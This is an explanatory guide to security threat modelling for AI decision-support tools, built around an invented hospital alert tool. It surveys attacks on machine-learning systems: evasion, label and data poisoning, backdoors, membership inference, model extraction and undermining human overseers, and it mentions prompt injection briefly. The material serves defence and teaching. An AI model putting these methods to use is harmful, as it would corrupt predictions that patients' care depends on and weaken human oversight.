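# Security Threat Modelling for AI Decision-Support Tools

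## What a threat model is and how a decision-support tool works

An AI decision-support tool is software that gives a person a score, forecast or recommendation to use in making a decision. Hospitals use these tools to warn staff when patients are getting worse, water authorities use them to forecast floods, and factories use them to predict when a machine will fail. A person still makes the decision but often relies on the output, so anyone who can change or block the output gains some influence over the decision. A threat model is a structured account of what someone could attack in such a system, who might do it, how, with what effect, and what the owners do about it. The attacks covered here are intrusion, data theft, denial of service and the manipulation of predictions.

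Definitions of threat modelling differ in how much of a system's life they cover. The Threat Modeling Manifesto defines it as "analyzing representations of a system to highlight concerns about security and privacy characteristics", whether early on or at any later time. ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, places it in the design and development phases in its standard *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025). The broader definition suits decision-support tools better, because a model that learns from data can change after delivery whenever its owners retrain it.

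### The four questions

The usual framework for threat modelling consists of four questions, which security consultant Adam Shostack developed between 2006 and 2014 and published in his book *Threat Modeling: Designing for Security*. *Understanding the Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling* (Shostack, 2024) words the first two as "What are we working on?" and "What can go wrong?" The third asks how the team will deal with those problems. The fourth, which the team asks once the work is finished, is whether it did the job well.

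A team answers the first question with a description, often a diagram of how data flow through the system. Shostack prefers "working on" to "building" because a team that asks what it is building tends to reopen every old decision. The second question leaves out the word "threat" so that a nurse or a finance director can answer it without a debate over terms. For the third, a team can reduce the risk with a control, eliminate it by dropping the feature that creates it, accept it, or transfer it to someone else. Deciding not to do something also counts as a result. Shostack gives the example of a sign-up process that collects pictures of identity documents nobody uses again, where the sensible course is to stop collecting them. The last question covers whether the work was effective and efficient. In the Manifesto's version, the standard is a "good enough" job, which takes some pressure off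 beginners.

Shostack claims that the framework organises most modern work in the field. He sells training in it and has ties to two of its prominent adopters. He is one of the Manifesto's fifteen authors, and he was lead trainer for the courses behind MITRE and MDIC's *Playbook for Threat Modeling Medical Devices* (2021), which the US Food and Drug Administration paid for. But *Shostack's Four Question Frame for Threat Modeling* also lists Google, Amazon's cloud business and the US Medicare agency as users. Shostack adds that the questions work less well for people who only use a technology. A hospital that buys its tool from a vendor is somewhere between builder and user. It can change its network and ward routines but probably not the model, so its answer to "what are we working on?" is the installation, and the vendor needs its own threat model.

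### The path of one prediction

The ward alert tool is an invented hospital early-warning tool that serves as the running illustration. Its job is to tell staff that an inpatient is deteriorating before the patient is in obvious trouble. Take one patient whose breathing has quickened overnight:

1. A bedside monitor measures pulse and oxygen, a nurse types in the breathing rate, and the laboratory sends a blood result. All of it lands in the patient's electronic record. This is the source data.
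2. Every 15 minutes the tool copies the latest values and arranges them in the fixed form that the model expects. Where a value is missing, it has to substitute something, such as the last known one.
3. The model, a mathematical function with a large set of adjustable numbers inside it, turns those inputs into a score. A higher score means a higher estimated chance of deterioration.
4. The tool compares the score with an alert threshold. At or above the threshold it sends an alert; below it, nothing happens.
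5. A nurse sees the alert, goes to the bed, measures again, and calls a doctor or does not.

ETSI uses "prediction" for the primary output of an AI system, whether or not it concerns the future, and says recommendations and decisions may follow. Here, the score is the prediction and the alert follows it. Somebody at the hospital or the vendor chose the threshold, which is separate from the model. A person who quietly raised it could suppress alerts without changing the model or any patient records.

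How quickly a tool must deliver results depends on how people use it. MITRE and MDIC use the example of a fictional ankle monitor that estimates stroke risk. The patient wears it at night, a phone app uploads the readings daily, an algorithm in the cloud analyses them, and a doctor first looks at the results after a week. The device can store two weeks of readings, and the patient gets an email reminder only after 72 hours without an upload. In the ward illustration, a 72-hour gap would mean 288 lost rounds of scoring.

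Training sets the model's adjustable numbers. An algorithm goes through the records of earlier patients, each labelled with whether the patient deteriorated, and changes the numbers step by step to reduce the model's errors. The model learns whatever patterns the records contain, including their mistakes, without anyone writing down a rule such as "fast breathing plus low oxygen is dangerous". The numbers stay fixed while the tool is in use. Retraining repeats the process with newer records because treatments, equipment and patients change.

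Retraining can also introduce errors. If alerts lead to early treatment and the treatment works, the new records will include patients who had alarming values but did well. A model retrained on those records without accounting for the treatment will learn that such values are safe.

The description so far applies to predictive models, such as the one that produces the score in the ward illustration. These models take a fixed set of inputs and return a number or a category. A language model takes text and generates text, and its input, the prompt, can combine questions, instructions and background material. This difference matters for security because a language model could follow a sentence in a doctor's note as a command, whereas a blood result entered into a predictive model can only be a wrong number. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of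 attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), also separates predictive from generative AI. Predictive systems still dominated industrial applications when the taxonomy came out, according to the summary by the OECD (2026).

### The ward alert tool in figures

A tool like this will unavoidably make two kinds of error. A false alarm is an alert for a patient who is not deteriorating, and a missed case is a deteriorating patient who gets no alert. Lowering the threshold catches more deteriorating patients but causes more false alarms, and raising it does the reverse. The baseline figures below are invented for the illustration.

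| Baseline figure | Fixed value | What follows per day |
|---|---|---|
| Inpatients | 400, rescored every 15 minutes | 38,400 scores |
| Patients who deteriorate | 3 a day | 397 patients who do not |
| Deteriorating patients the tool flags | 60% | 1.8 flagged, 1.2 missed by the tool |
| Other patients the tool flags wrongly | 5% a day | about 20 false alarms |
| Deterioration staff recognise in time, with the tool | 80% | 2.4 patients |
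| Deterioration staff recognise in time, without it | 65% | 1.95 patients |

Staff therefore see about 22 alerts a day, of which fewer than two, or roughly one in twelve, are real. The proportion is this low because 397 of the 400 patients are not deteriorating, and a 5% false-alarm rate among them produces about 20 false alarms a day. The 5% counts patients per day, not scores. Each patient gets 96 scores a day, and if each score carried an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, more than 99% of stable patients would set one off daily.

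The 80% can exceed the tool's own 60% because nurses and doctors keep looking for themselves. If staff and the tool missed patients independently, together they would catch 86%. The figure in the illustration is lower because both tend to miss patients whose measurements look normal, and because people who get twenty false alarms a day will disregard some true ones. The benefit of the tool is the gap between 80% and 65%, which is 0.45 patients a day, or about 164 a year.

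### The vocabulary of security

An asset is anything in the system worth protecting. *Common Cybersecurity Terminology* (2020), a glossary from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), includes applications, equipment and personnel in the term. In the ward example, the assets include the patient records, the model, the threshold setting, the scores, and the availability of the service. Availability is easy to leave off the list because it isn't shown on a network diagram.

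A vulnerability, in the most common definition in NIST's glossary entry *vulnerability*, is a weakness in a system, its procedures, its controls or its implementation that a threat source could exploit or trigger. One example is a login that a whole ward shares. A threat is the harmful thing that could happen, such as a stranger using that login to alter blood results. Most definitions in NIST's entry *threat* describe a circumstance or event with the potential to do harm, but one equates a threat with the likelihood or frequency of the harmful event. Shostack + Associates' *The Ultimate Beginner's Guide to Threat Modeling* warns that some security communities also use "threat" for the attacker. It is better to use separate terms for the attacker and the event, because one attacker can cause several events.

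NIST's entry *attack surface* defines the term as the set of points on a system's boundary where an attacker can try to enter it, cause an effect on it, or extract data from it. Someone who swaps a bedside sensor, for example, can affect the score through a false reading without breaking into anything. *AI Threats*, a No Starch Press book chapter on securing AI systems, gives the example of a mobile phone, whose attack surface grows with every additional app or connection. In the ward illustration, the attack surface includes the monitors, the laboratory link, the keyboards, the vendor's update channel, the alert screens, and the place where the vendor keeps its training records, which may be far from the hospital.

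Risk combines how bad an event would be with how likely it is. NIST's entry for *risk* describes it as "typically a function of" those two things but doesn't specify the function, so two people can agree on every fact about a threat and still rank it differently.

What an attack damages is one or more of three properties, which NIST's *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (2004) takes over from US law. Examples from the ward illustration:

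- Confidentiality means that data stay secret from people with no right to them. It fails when an outsider copies the patient records.
- Integrity means that data and outputs stay correct. It fails when someone alters a blood result and a sick patient gets a low score.
- Availability means that the service stays usable. It fails when someone floods the server with requests and the scores stop.

The 2004 standard defines a loss of integrity as the unauthorised modification or destruction of information. This definition fits stored records well but predictions less well. A model generates each prediction anew, and an input that was misleading from the start can make the prediction wrong even if no one has altered any file. For a decision-support tool, integrity therefore has to cover the outputs as well as the files.

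The three properties can differ greatly in importance within one system. One of the standard's worked examples is a power plant whose live sensor data do not need to be secret, but where a loss of either integrity or availability would have a high impact. "High" is the top of three grades and includes loss of life. A tool that warns when patients are dying would also be graded high for both integrity and availability, so the grades cannot be used to decide whether a wrong score is worse than no score.

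### Attack, error and drift

CISA defines an attacker as a party who acts with malicious intent to compromise an information system. Threat sources are a broader category, and one definition in NIST's *threat source* entry includes technical failures, human error and natural disasters as well as malicious people, because any of them may trigger the same weakness.

Suppose, in the ward illustration, that the software importing blood results never checks whether a value is plausible. A malicious insider could exploit this by entering a reassuring number for one patient, or a laboratory could accidentally cause errors for every patient by changing its units of measurement. Either way, the model receives a number that does not mean what it meant in training and calculates a wrong score from it. Nothing in the calculation shows whether the error was deliberate or accidental. Training data have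 the same ambiguity because bad records can get in through deliberate tampering or poor cleaning, as No Starch Press notes.

Drift is slower. It happens when the conditions in which a model is used gradually stop matching its training data. For example, the hospital buys new monitors, winter brings a different mix of illnesses, or doctors adopt a new drug that lowers the pulse. The model's errors grow even though the model itself has not changed. To staff on the ward, drift looks much like a slow attack, because in both cases the tool gradually gets worse.

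They are hard to tell apart partly because the tool normally misses 1.2 cases and raises 20 false alarms a day, so a single bad score is not evidence that anything unusual has happened. Counting over a longer period is of limited help. In the illustration, 21 patients deteriorate in a week and the tool should flag about 13 of them. If the patients are independent of one another, an undamaged tool will flag eight or fewer in about one week in 28, or roughly twice a year, by chance alone. Even a count too low to be explained by chance would not identify the cause.

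The cause matters because the remedies conflict. The usual remedy for drift is to retrain on recent records. But if an attacker has been corrupting those records, retraining builds the corruption into the model, and it stays there until somebody retrains on clean records.

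## Describing the system, its users and its attackers

A team that retrains a model on recent records needs to know who could have written to those records. A data-flow diagram shows this by mapping the parts of a system, the data that move between them, and the trust boundaries, where data or commands pass between parts that the owners trust to different degrees. The diagram has to include ordinary servers and logins as well as the model, because an AI system's security is closely tied to that of the infrastructure it runs on, as NIST notes in *COSAiS Use Cases*.

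*Secure Human Oversight of AI* (Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, 2025) sets out the usual diagram symbols. A rectangle represents an external entity such as a user, a circle represents a process, and two parallel lines represent stored data. Arrows show data flows, and dashed lines show boundaries. Two concentric circles represent a group of processes that a more detailed diagram can break down, which keeps the top-level diagram readable.

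### The ward alert tool as a diagram

A practical way to diagram the illustrative ward alert tool is to start at the alert and work backwards, asking at each part where its data came from and who else can write there. The tool's model runs on a server in the hospital, but the vendor retrains it elsewhere and sends back new versions.

| Part and symbol | Data in and out | Trust boundary | Assets |
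|---|---|---|---|
| Monitors and keyboards (external entity) | Send pulse, oxygen and breathing rate to the record | Patients and visitors can touch the equipment, but only staff should write to the record | True readings, staff logins |
| Laboratory feed (external entity) | Sends blood results to the record | Laboratory system to hospital record | Correct values and units, a working link |
| Patient record (store) | Supplies the tool and the outcome labels | Many staff can write to it; the tool can only read | Secrecy and correctness of the records |
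| Feature preparation (process) | Copies the latest values, fills gaps, passes them to the model | The tool's own login to the record | That login, the rules for units and gaps |
| Model server (process) | Turns the values into a score | Only administrators can replace the model | Model file, correct scores, capacity for 38,400 scores a day |
| Threshold settings (store) | Supply the number that triggers an alert | Few people can change them, and every alert depends on them | The threshold value |
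| Alert display (process) | Shows alerts to the nurse | Hospital server to shared ward screens | Prompt and complete alerts, patients' names |
| Nurse (process) | Reads the alert, measures again, calls a doctor, writes notes | The tool advises; only staff can act | Attention, judgement, login |
| Outcome labels (store) | Send "deteriorated" or "did not" to the vendor | Ward notes become training material | Correct labels |
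| Retraining (process) | Takes in records and labels, returns a new model | Hospital to vendor and back | Training records, the new model |
| Vendor support (external entity) | Logs in to repair and update the tool | Internet to hospital server | Support account, update channel |

Any of these flows can fail by stopping or by carrying wrong information. If the laboratory feed stops, the newest blood result in the record gets older, and a check on its time stamp would reveal the problem. If the feed carries false results, that check would miss the problem because the time stamps are current and nothing is missing. Both failures are worth noting beside each arrow while the diagram is being drawn, because the person who knows how that link works is usually in the room.

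Threat modelling can also begin with the assets. *Asset-centric Threat Modeling for AI-based Systems* (von der Assen, Sharif and colleagues, 2024) presents ThreatFinderAI, a tool designed this way. The user names a key asset and the security property that matters most for it, then draws the system using a library of 72 symbols, each standing for a type of AI asset. The tool extracts the assets from the drawing and looks up known threats to each one.

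In the main test of ThreatFinderAI, four experts in security and data science first made a threat model of a clinical-data platform under development and found 44 threats. Seven people with no cybersecurity knowledge then rebuilt the threat model with the software. The experts judged that four of the seven, including a pharmacist with little or no understanding of AI, had found every relevant threat. This is weaker evidence for the software than it looks, because its library of 96 threats already contained all 44 and no comparison group worked without it. The participants also received a description of the architecture instead of having to work one out, so the test shows little about whether a team would remember to include everything in its diagram.

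The choice of key asset can also hide other assets. In a second trial, a law firm wanted to draft letters with a language model and chose the confidentiality of customer data as its main concern. The software then displayed only four of the ten assets in the drawing. The firm gave integrity a lower priority because an adviser would check every letter by hand. A hospital that started from confidentiality could overlook the alert threshold, which is not secret but can silence every alert if changed.

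### Choices that change the diagram

Where the model runs determines which data leave the building. If the vendor hosted the ward tool, 38,400 sets of patient values a day would cross the internet, an internet failure would stop the scores, and the vendor's administrators would become insiders. But hospital administrators could no longer copy or replace the model file, because it would not be on their server.

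NIST (2026) describes two useful contrasts in a January draft outline on securing predictive AI. Each covers both a model on the owner's premises and one that a third party hosts in the cloud.

- In predictive maintenance, the model analyses sensor data from machines, predicts failures and triggers work orders automatically. The data are proprietary, and the owner updates the model according to the maintenance that the machines actually needed.
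- In candidate screening, the model scans résumés, predicts which applicants will succeed and automates the first round of selection. The input comes from the public, and the owner updates the model after successful and unsuccessful interviews and hires.

An outsider who wants to change a maintenance forecast must first get access to a sensor or the network. An applicant can send the screening model any text, because the employer has invited applications. The ward tool falls between these two because its inputs are private but the patient wears the sensors.

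The tools also differ in their outcome labels. A mechanic who carries out a work order can see whether the part was worn. Nobody finds out how a rejected applicant would have done in the job, so if an attacker made the screening model reject good candidates, the next round of training data would contain no outcomes that reveal the error. The person's place in the process also varies. A recruiter may see only the candidates who passed, and a mechanic gets an order that no one has reviewed. The tool shows a ward nurse only the patients who set off an alert, but she can still check on the others.

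A model that stays fixed after delivery needs no label feed, so corrupted records cannot enter that way, but the model is exposed to drift. It was still trained on data, and von der Assen and colleagues advise including data collection in the system diagram even for a pre-trained model, where a service provider may have collected the data out of the customer's sight.

In its outline, NIST assumes that a security failure would have a moderate impact. That is one level too low for the ward tool, and NIST says it intends to revisit the assumption. The project page is now called *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, after a change in official terminology. In October 2026 it still listed no fuller draft on predictive AI.

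### The person who reads the output

A diagram that ends at the alert display leaves out the nurse, who decides whether to act on an alert. Ditz and colleagues, several of whom work at Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, study human oversight, in which people watch an AI system and step in when it goes wrong. They draw the overseer as a process at the centre of the diagram, with trust boundaries separating that person from the AI system, its users, the managers and any outside advisory board. In the ward example, a forged email from the chief physician telling staff to ignore alerts during "maintenance" would cross the boundary between managers and nurses without changing the tool.

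To confidentiality, integrity and availability the paper adds four assets, which it takes from earlier work on what makes oversight effective:

- Epistemic access means that overseers understand the system well enough to notice when it is wrong. An attacker who secretly alters the model erodes it, because what the staff have learned about the tool no longer holds.
- Causal power is the ability to intervene. An attacker can remove it by cutting the network between the overseers and the system.
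- Self-control means that overseers decide their own actions. Threats undermine it, and so does a stolen login, since the system then records the attacker's actions as theirs.
- Fitting intentions means that overseers want to do the job properly. Bribery attacks this asset directly.

This list makes some attacks easier to see. Suppose the ward tool had a second screen showing which measurements had raised a patient's score. An attacker who disabled only that screen would leave the alerts running but make them harder to check. Ditz and colleagues describe a similar problem in their worked example, a tool that helps doctors diagnose eye disease from retinal scans. The scanner can keep working for emergencies when the clinic's network is down, but doctors lose the systems they need to oversee its results effectively. An attack that makes one part of the system unavailable can therefore make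 wrong outputs from another part harder to catch.

The eye clinic also has a problem that the paper calls role duality. The doctors use the tool's suggestions and are responsible for overseeing it, so a doctor has a reason not to look too closely when careful oversight would expose their own mistake. In the ward illustration, the same nurse types in the breathing rate, responds to the alert and writes the notes that later become an outcome label, so a single stolen ward login could affect the input, the response and the training data.

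The analysis is theoretical, and Ditz and colleagues did not test any of the attacks. They deliberately left the clinic example incomplete. They do not estimate how often anyone bribes or threatens an overseer, or establish how often an honest and attentive nurse would catch a wrong score. The paper is useful to a hospital as a list of things to draw and ask about.

### Who might attack

An attacker profile records an attacker's goals, access and knowledge. Ditz and colleagues mention criminals who attack AI systems for ransom and governments that attack another country's infrastructure. The experts who modelled the clinical-data platform listed malicious users, outsiders, infrastructure administrators and automated programs such as bots. For the ward illustration, six profiles cover most attackers.

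| Attacker | Goal | Starting access | Knowledge of the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extortionist | Payment for restoring the service or keeping records secret | The internet, perhaps a stolen login | Little, and needs little |
| Data thief | Patient records to sell or use | The same, or the vendor's copy of the records | Where the records are |
| Insider | Money, revenge, or hiding a mistake | A genuine login, sometimes the labels or the threshold | Ward routines and typical alerts |
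| Person scored by the tool | Quicker attention, or an earlier discharge | Their own sensors and what they tell staff | Experience and hearsay |
| Supplier | Commercial advantage | The model, its updates and the support account | Nearly complete |
| State | Disruption or intelligence | Whatever time and money can obtain, including suppliers and staff | Potentially complete |

The table can include honest suppliers, because anyone who breaks into a supplier's systems gains the supplier's access. The motive of the person being scored varies the most between tools. Almost every job applicant wants a better score, but few patients want a hospital to overlook their illness.

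"Access" also covers several powers. The taxonomy from NIST (2025) separates control over the training data, the model, the source code and the inputs to a finished model from query access, which only lets an attacker submit inputs and see the outputs. It also distinguishes attackers who can choose the labels on training examples from those who cannot. The ward nurse in the illustration controls some inputs and influences some labels. A programmer at the vendor may control the source code but be unable to see any of the ward's patients.

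### How much the attacker knows

Security researchers sort an attacker's knowledge of a system into three levels. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the system, including the training data and the model's design. NIST explains that researchers study such a strong attacker mainly to test a system and its defences against the worst case. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the system's inner workings but may be able to query it. In a grey-box attack, the attacker's knowledge is somewhere in between. For example, they might know the model's design but not its parameters.

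According to NIST, grey-box knowledge of how a system prepares data for its model matters especially in healthcare. Suppose the ward tool fills every gap in its data with the last known value. A patient who knows this, but nothing about the model itself, could take off the oxygen sensor after a good reading, and the model would keep receiving that reading.

NIST calls black-box attacks the most practical because they use the interfaces that ordinary users have. *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023), a survey of 271 people who work with AI, suggests some caution. In the survey, organisations generally either let outsiders query a model and see its outputs or gave them no access at all. The paper concludes that research on black-box evasion (changing inputs so that a finished model gives a wrong output) and model stealing often assumes an impractical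 number of queries, and that poisoning research assumes attackers can alter an impractical share of the training data.

In the ward illustration, an attacker who tested values in one patient's record would get one answer every 15 minutes, or 96 a day. NIST reports that recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, but 1,000 would take more than ten days here, and false values would remain in a live record that staff read. An attacker who could send inputs straight to the model server would not face this delay. A threat model should therefore state how many queries each route allows and how quickly, not just describe the access as "black-box".

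An attacker's knowledge can also change during an attack. An extortionist who knew nothing about the model on Monday may have copied the model file by Friday. A cautious team will assume white-box knowledge when it tests defences. It will also note which attacks work with much less knowledge, since more people could carry those out.

### What diagrams often leave out

The label feed is easy to leave out of the description because it plays no part in producing today's alert, but anyone who can edit the outcome notes can influence a future model, sometimes by changing only a small number of labels. If the illustrative hospital stores one label per patient per day, a year's data contain 146,000 labels, of which 1,095 are "deteriorated". An insider who changed 110 of those to "did not" would alter less than 0.1% of all labels but a tenth of the examples from which the model learns to recognise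 deterioration. When the event is rare, the overall share of data that an attacker can alter is therefore a poor measure of the danger.

The threshold file may hold a single number, and a team can easily treat it as part of the model. If the diagram does not show it separately, nobody asks who can change it. Checks on the records, the model and the scores would not reveal a raised threshold. The ward would get fewer alerts, which a manager might welcome as a reduction in false alarms. NIST's 2026 draft includes model and data-pipeline settings in the configuration an organisation has to track, and warns that even minor changes could significantly alter a model's behaviour.

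The vendor's support account tends to be missing from the diagram because it belongs to another organisation and is used only when something breaks. It may reach the model, the threshold and the patient data at once, bypassing the boundaries between them. If the vendor uses one support login for all its customers, an intruder who steals it gains access to every hospital that runs the tool. To draw the account as a separate arrow, the team at least has to find out what it can reach, who holds the password, and whether it stays open between repairs.

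## Listing the attacks systematically

Drawing the vendor's support account as an arrow shows a team what the account can reach, but not what someone could do with it. To work that out, the team needs to ask the same questions about every part of the diagram. Otherwise people will probably name the attacks they have heard about most recently and stop there. STRIDE, a set of six threat categories that Microsoft developed, is a widely used way to do this. These are the categories, with examples from the ward illustration:

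- Spoofing means pretending to be someone or something else. A laptop on the hospital network could pose as the laboratory system and send false blood results.
- Tampering means changing data, code or settings without permission, for example by raising the alert threshold.
- Repudiation means denying an action when nobody can prove who did it. If a whole ward shares a login, the hospital cannot show who changed an outcome label. People often forget this category, according to Embrace The Red's *Threat modeling a machine learning system*, a 2020 account of a practice project named Husky AI.
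- Information disclosure means that someone sees data they have no right to see. A visitor could read patients' names on a shared screen.
- Denial of service makes the tool unavailable or too slow to use.
- Elevation of privilege means gaining more rights than the owners granted. A software flaw might let an ordinary ward login edit the threshold.

### STRIDE applied to the ward alert tool

Some categories apply only to certain symbols in the diagram. *Holistic Cyber Threat Modeling for Machine Learning-Based Systems*, a 2025 healthcare study by Jaal and Bahsi, uses the standard matching of categories to symbols. Spoofing and repudiation apply to an external entity. Tampering, information disclosure and denial of service apply to a data flow, and the same three plus repudiation apply to a data store. All six categories apply to a process. The table below uses the initials of the categories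 and gives one threat that a team could easily miss for each part of the illustrative tool.

| Part | Categories | A threat that is easy to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Monitors and keyboards (entity) | S, R | A healthy visitor wears the patient's sensor (S) |
| Laboratory feed (entity) | S, R | The laboratory denies having sent a result (R) |
| Vendor support (entity) | S, R | The vendor denies a change, and the hospital has no log (R) |
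| Patient record (store) | T, R, I, D | Someone backdates a reading (T) |
| Threshold settings (store) | T, R, I, D | Someone deletes the number, so no score can trigger an alert (D) |
| Outcome labels (store) | T, R, I, D | The labels reveal which patients deteriorated (I) |
| Feature preparation (process) | All six | Someone changes the rule for filling gaps (T) |
| Model server (process) | All six | A substitute server returns reassuring scores (S) |
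| Alert display (process) | All six | The screen freezes on an hour-old list (D) |
| Nurse (process) | All six | False alarms use up her attention (D) |
| Retraining (process) | All six | The training software gains the right to overwrite the live model (E) |

The eleven parts give 48 combinations of part and category. If the diagram also has twelve arrows, these add 36 more, for a total of 84. At five minutes each, the team would need seven hours before it discussed any defences. Jaal and Bahsi mention a shorter version for large systems, in which the team examines only the data flows that cross a trust boundary. In the ward illustration, this version would miss a changed threshold unless somebody had drawn an arrow from the administrator who sets it.

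The symbol used for the model also affects which threats a team finds. Jaal and Bahsi criticise earlier studies for drawing the model as an external entity. Only spoofing and repudiation apply to an external entity, so a team working from such a diagram would never ask whether someone could alter or copy the model. Their own diagram has a data store for the model registry, which holds the model's versions and information about them.

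### Where STRIDE says too little

STRIDE works well for the ordinary software around a model. In the ward illustration, it leads quickly to the shared login, the threshold file and the support account. It is less helpful with attacks that exploit what the model has learned. Specialists classify evasion, for example, in different ways. Embrace The Red had trouble placing it, settled on spoofing, and then listed it under tampering in an appendix. Jaal and Bahsi treat it as tampering with the query that carries patient data to the model. Microsoft's guidance, *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies* (Marshall, Parikh and colleagues, 2019), compares targeted evasion to elevation of privilege, because the attacker now controls the model, and random misclassification to a temporary denial of service.

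A team could go through all six categories without thinking of evasion at all. For example, a patient who takes off the oxygen sensor after a good reading hasn't impersonated anyone, altered a stored value or gained any new rights, but the score is wrong. If the team does list evasion, it doesn't matter much which label it chooses.

Membership inference is also hard to classify. The attacker submits ordinary queries and works out from the ordinary answers whether a given person's record was in the training data, without any record leaving the database. Marshall and colleagues class this as a privacy issue rather than a security issue, but include it because the two fields overlap.

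STRIDE also examines each part separately, but a false outcome label does its damage in another part, the retrained model, perhaps months later. Under the usual rule, a team trusts anything that stays inside one boundary and does not search it for threats. For training data, Marshall and colleagues instead advise teams to assume that an attacker has compromised both the data and its provider, and to plan how to detect the bad records and recover. Their review questions include how the owners would notice wrong outputs that cause no error reports, and whether they could trace a bad record to the point where it entered the dataset.

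In 2019 they judged data poisoning to be the greatest security threat in machine learning, because there were no standard ways to detect or prevent it. They did not base this on a count of incidents. The questions still suit the hospital in the illustration, because its outcome labels come from its own staff, inside its boundary.

### NIST's taxonomy for predictive AI

A catalogue of attacks on learning systems can fill many of these gaps. Vassilev and colleagues sort the attacks on predictive AI by the attacker's goal and then by the capabilities that each attack needs:

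- An availability breakdown disrupts other people's timely and reliable access to the system. An energy-latency attack needs only query access. Data poisoning needs control of some training data, and model poisoning needs control of the model's parameters. NIST counts poisoning here when it spoils the model for everyone.
- An integrity violation makes the system produce predictions that suit the attacker. Evasion needs control of the input to the finished model, and an attacker who doesn't know the model also needs query access. Targeted poisoning, which aims at a few chosen cases, needs control of training data. Model poisoning can serve this goal too.
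- A privacy compromise leaks restricted information about the training data or the model. Membership inference, model extraction and the reconstruction of training records can all work through query access.

NIST calls the last goal "privacy" because researchers who study attacks on machine learning do, though security specialists would usually call it "confidentiality". Here the word also covers the secrecy of the model itself.

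According to NIST, backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that need control of both the training data and the later input, because the attacker has to plant a pattern and then present it. An attacker who controls the source code can also plant one, particularly when the owner outsources the training. In the ward illustration, a patient can influence a few inputs but not the labels, so could attempt evasion but would struggle to plant a backdoor. A ward nurse has some control over both inputs and labels. A team can check each attacker profile this way and set aside the attacks that person could not carry out.

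An attacker with limited control of labels may still be able to poison the training data. NIST has a separate category, clean-label poisoning, for attackers who can add or change training examples but cannot choose their labels. For example, a patient who kept disturbing a sensor would leave odd readings in next year's training data, even though a nurse decided the label.

NIST deliberately limits its taxonomy to attacks on machine learning. It says many AI systems are also susceptible to attacks that look more like traditional hacking, including attacks on the platforms they run on, but it leaves these to conventional taxonomies. A hospital that built its list from NIST's taxonomy alone would include membership inference but not an attacker who logs in and downloads all the records. It would also miss ransomware, floods of network traffic and probably a changed threshold. For most hospitals,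 these omissions would matter more than anything on the list, because the missing attacks require no knowledge of machine learning.

One conventional taxonomy that covers them is ATT&CK, a catalogue of intruders' methods from the US research organisation MITRE. MITRE ATT&CK's *Updates* (2026) lists 15 tactics and 227 techniques for enterprise systems in the October 2026 release. A ward team will not go through all 227, but the hospital's security staff can use the techniques to check how an intruder might get in and move around.

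### ATLAS, OWASP and the Japanese guide

MITRE also maintains ATLAS, which organises attacks on AI into tactics and techniques, as ATT&CK does for other cyberattacks. A tactic is what the attacker wants to achieve at one stage, and a technique is a way of achieving it. ATLAS links these to countermeasures and case studies, so analysts can use it to work out the steps of an attack and check whether anyone has carried out a similar one.

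MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) describes a "technique maturity" field, which records how much evidence there is that a technique works. "Feasible", for example, means that the technique has worked in a research or academic setting. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, report that users can now filter the catalogue by maturity. This helps a hospital distinguish attacks described in laboratory papers from common crimes, which otherwise look alike on a list.

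ATLAS grew from 66 techniques in version 5.0.0 (September 2025) to 84 in version 5.1.0 (November 2025), and version 5.4.0 followed in February 2026, according to *MITRE ATLAS explained*, a guide by the security vendor Vectra AI. MITRE now releases new versions monthly, so a threat model should state which version the team used. Cunningham and Dotter describe a recent expansion in techniques against language models and agents (AI systems that take actions with little human oversight), so the increase does not mean that a predictive tool faces a quarter more attacks than before.

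OWASP, an open security community known for its list of web application risks, publishes short ranked lists that developers can use as checklists. Its Top 10 for LLM Applications covers software built on large language models. The third version came out on 4 August 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. Prompt injection ranks first, followed by sensitive information disclosure and excessive agency, which means giving an AI system too much power to act. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* lists supply chain risks, data and model poisoning, and unbounded consumption among the other seven.

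For this edition, OWASP (2026) tested its experts' judgement against thousands of real incidents. Prompt injection stayed first, even though Infosecurity Magazine reports relatively few recorded incidents of it. Practitioners may overestimate the danger, or victims may seldom recognise the attack. A ranking that combines opinion with incident data does not show which. The ward tool in the illustration takes no text prompt, so prompt injection does not apply to it, but it would if the vendor added a language model to summarise doctors' notes beside each alert. OWASP has a separate Top 10 for agents, and its list for web applications would be relevant to alert screens that run in a browser.

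Japan's AI Safety Institute (AISI) classifies attacks by technical method. *Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025) describes eleven types of attack and eleven impacts, then links the two. The current version, *Known Attacks and Their Impacts on AI Systems* (Japan AISI, 2026), is a second edition published in April. It adds a twelfth type, knowledge poisoning, which plants false information in material that a model consults while answering. It also broadens an entry on Rowhammer, an attack on a computer's physical memory, to cover side-channel attacks in general. All twelve types are grouped by where the attacker acts: training, the model, its input or its output.

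Separating attacks from impacts lets a team start with the harm it fears. A hospital worried about slow scores could look up "computational waste" in the 2025 paper's reverse-lookup table and find model poisoning and energy-latency attacks. But under "model malfunction", the table listed data poisoning, evasion and Rowhammer and omitted model poisoning, so a team looking for causes of wrong scores would not have been reminded that someone could swap the model. The 2026 edition includes that link. Like NIST's taxonomy, it excludes the theft of a model by someone who breaks in through a network device.

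### Combining STRIDE with attacks on machine learning

Jaal and Bahsi tried to put both kinds of attack in one list. Their example is a system for monitoring patients remotely. Sensors for blood sugar, heart rate and blood oxygen send readings through a phone app to a medical institution, where predictions from a model the institution develops itself help staff make decisions. Their diagram of the system has 39 elements, but they searched for threats only to the 14 in the machine-learning part.

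For each of these elements, they went through the STRIDE categories that apply and looked for both conventional attacks and attacks on machine learning. For the query that carries patient data to the model, they listed evasion under tampering, eavesdropping under information disclosure, and a flood of queries under denial of service. They also noted that one attack can enable another. An eavesdropper who collects enough queries and predictions could train an imitation of the model and use it to design inputs that fool the real one. An attacker who wants to extract the model may first have to use conventional hacking to get around the limit on queries.

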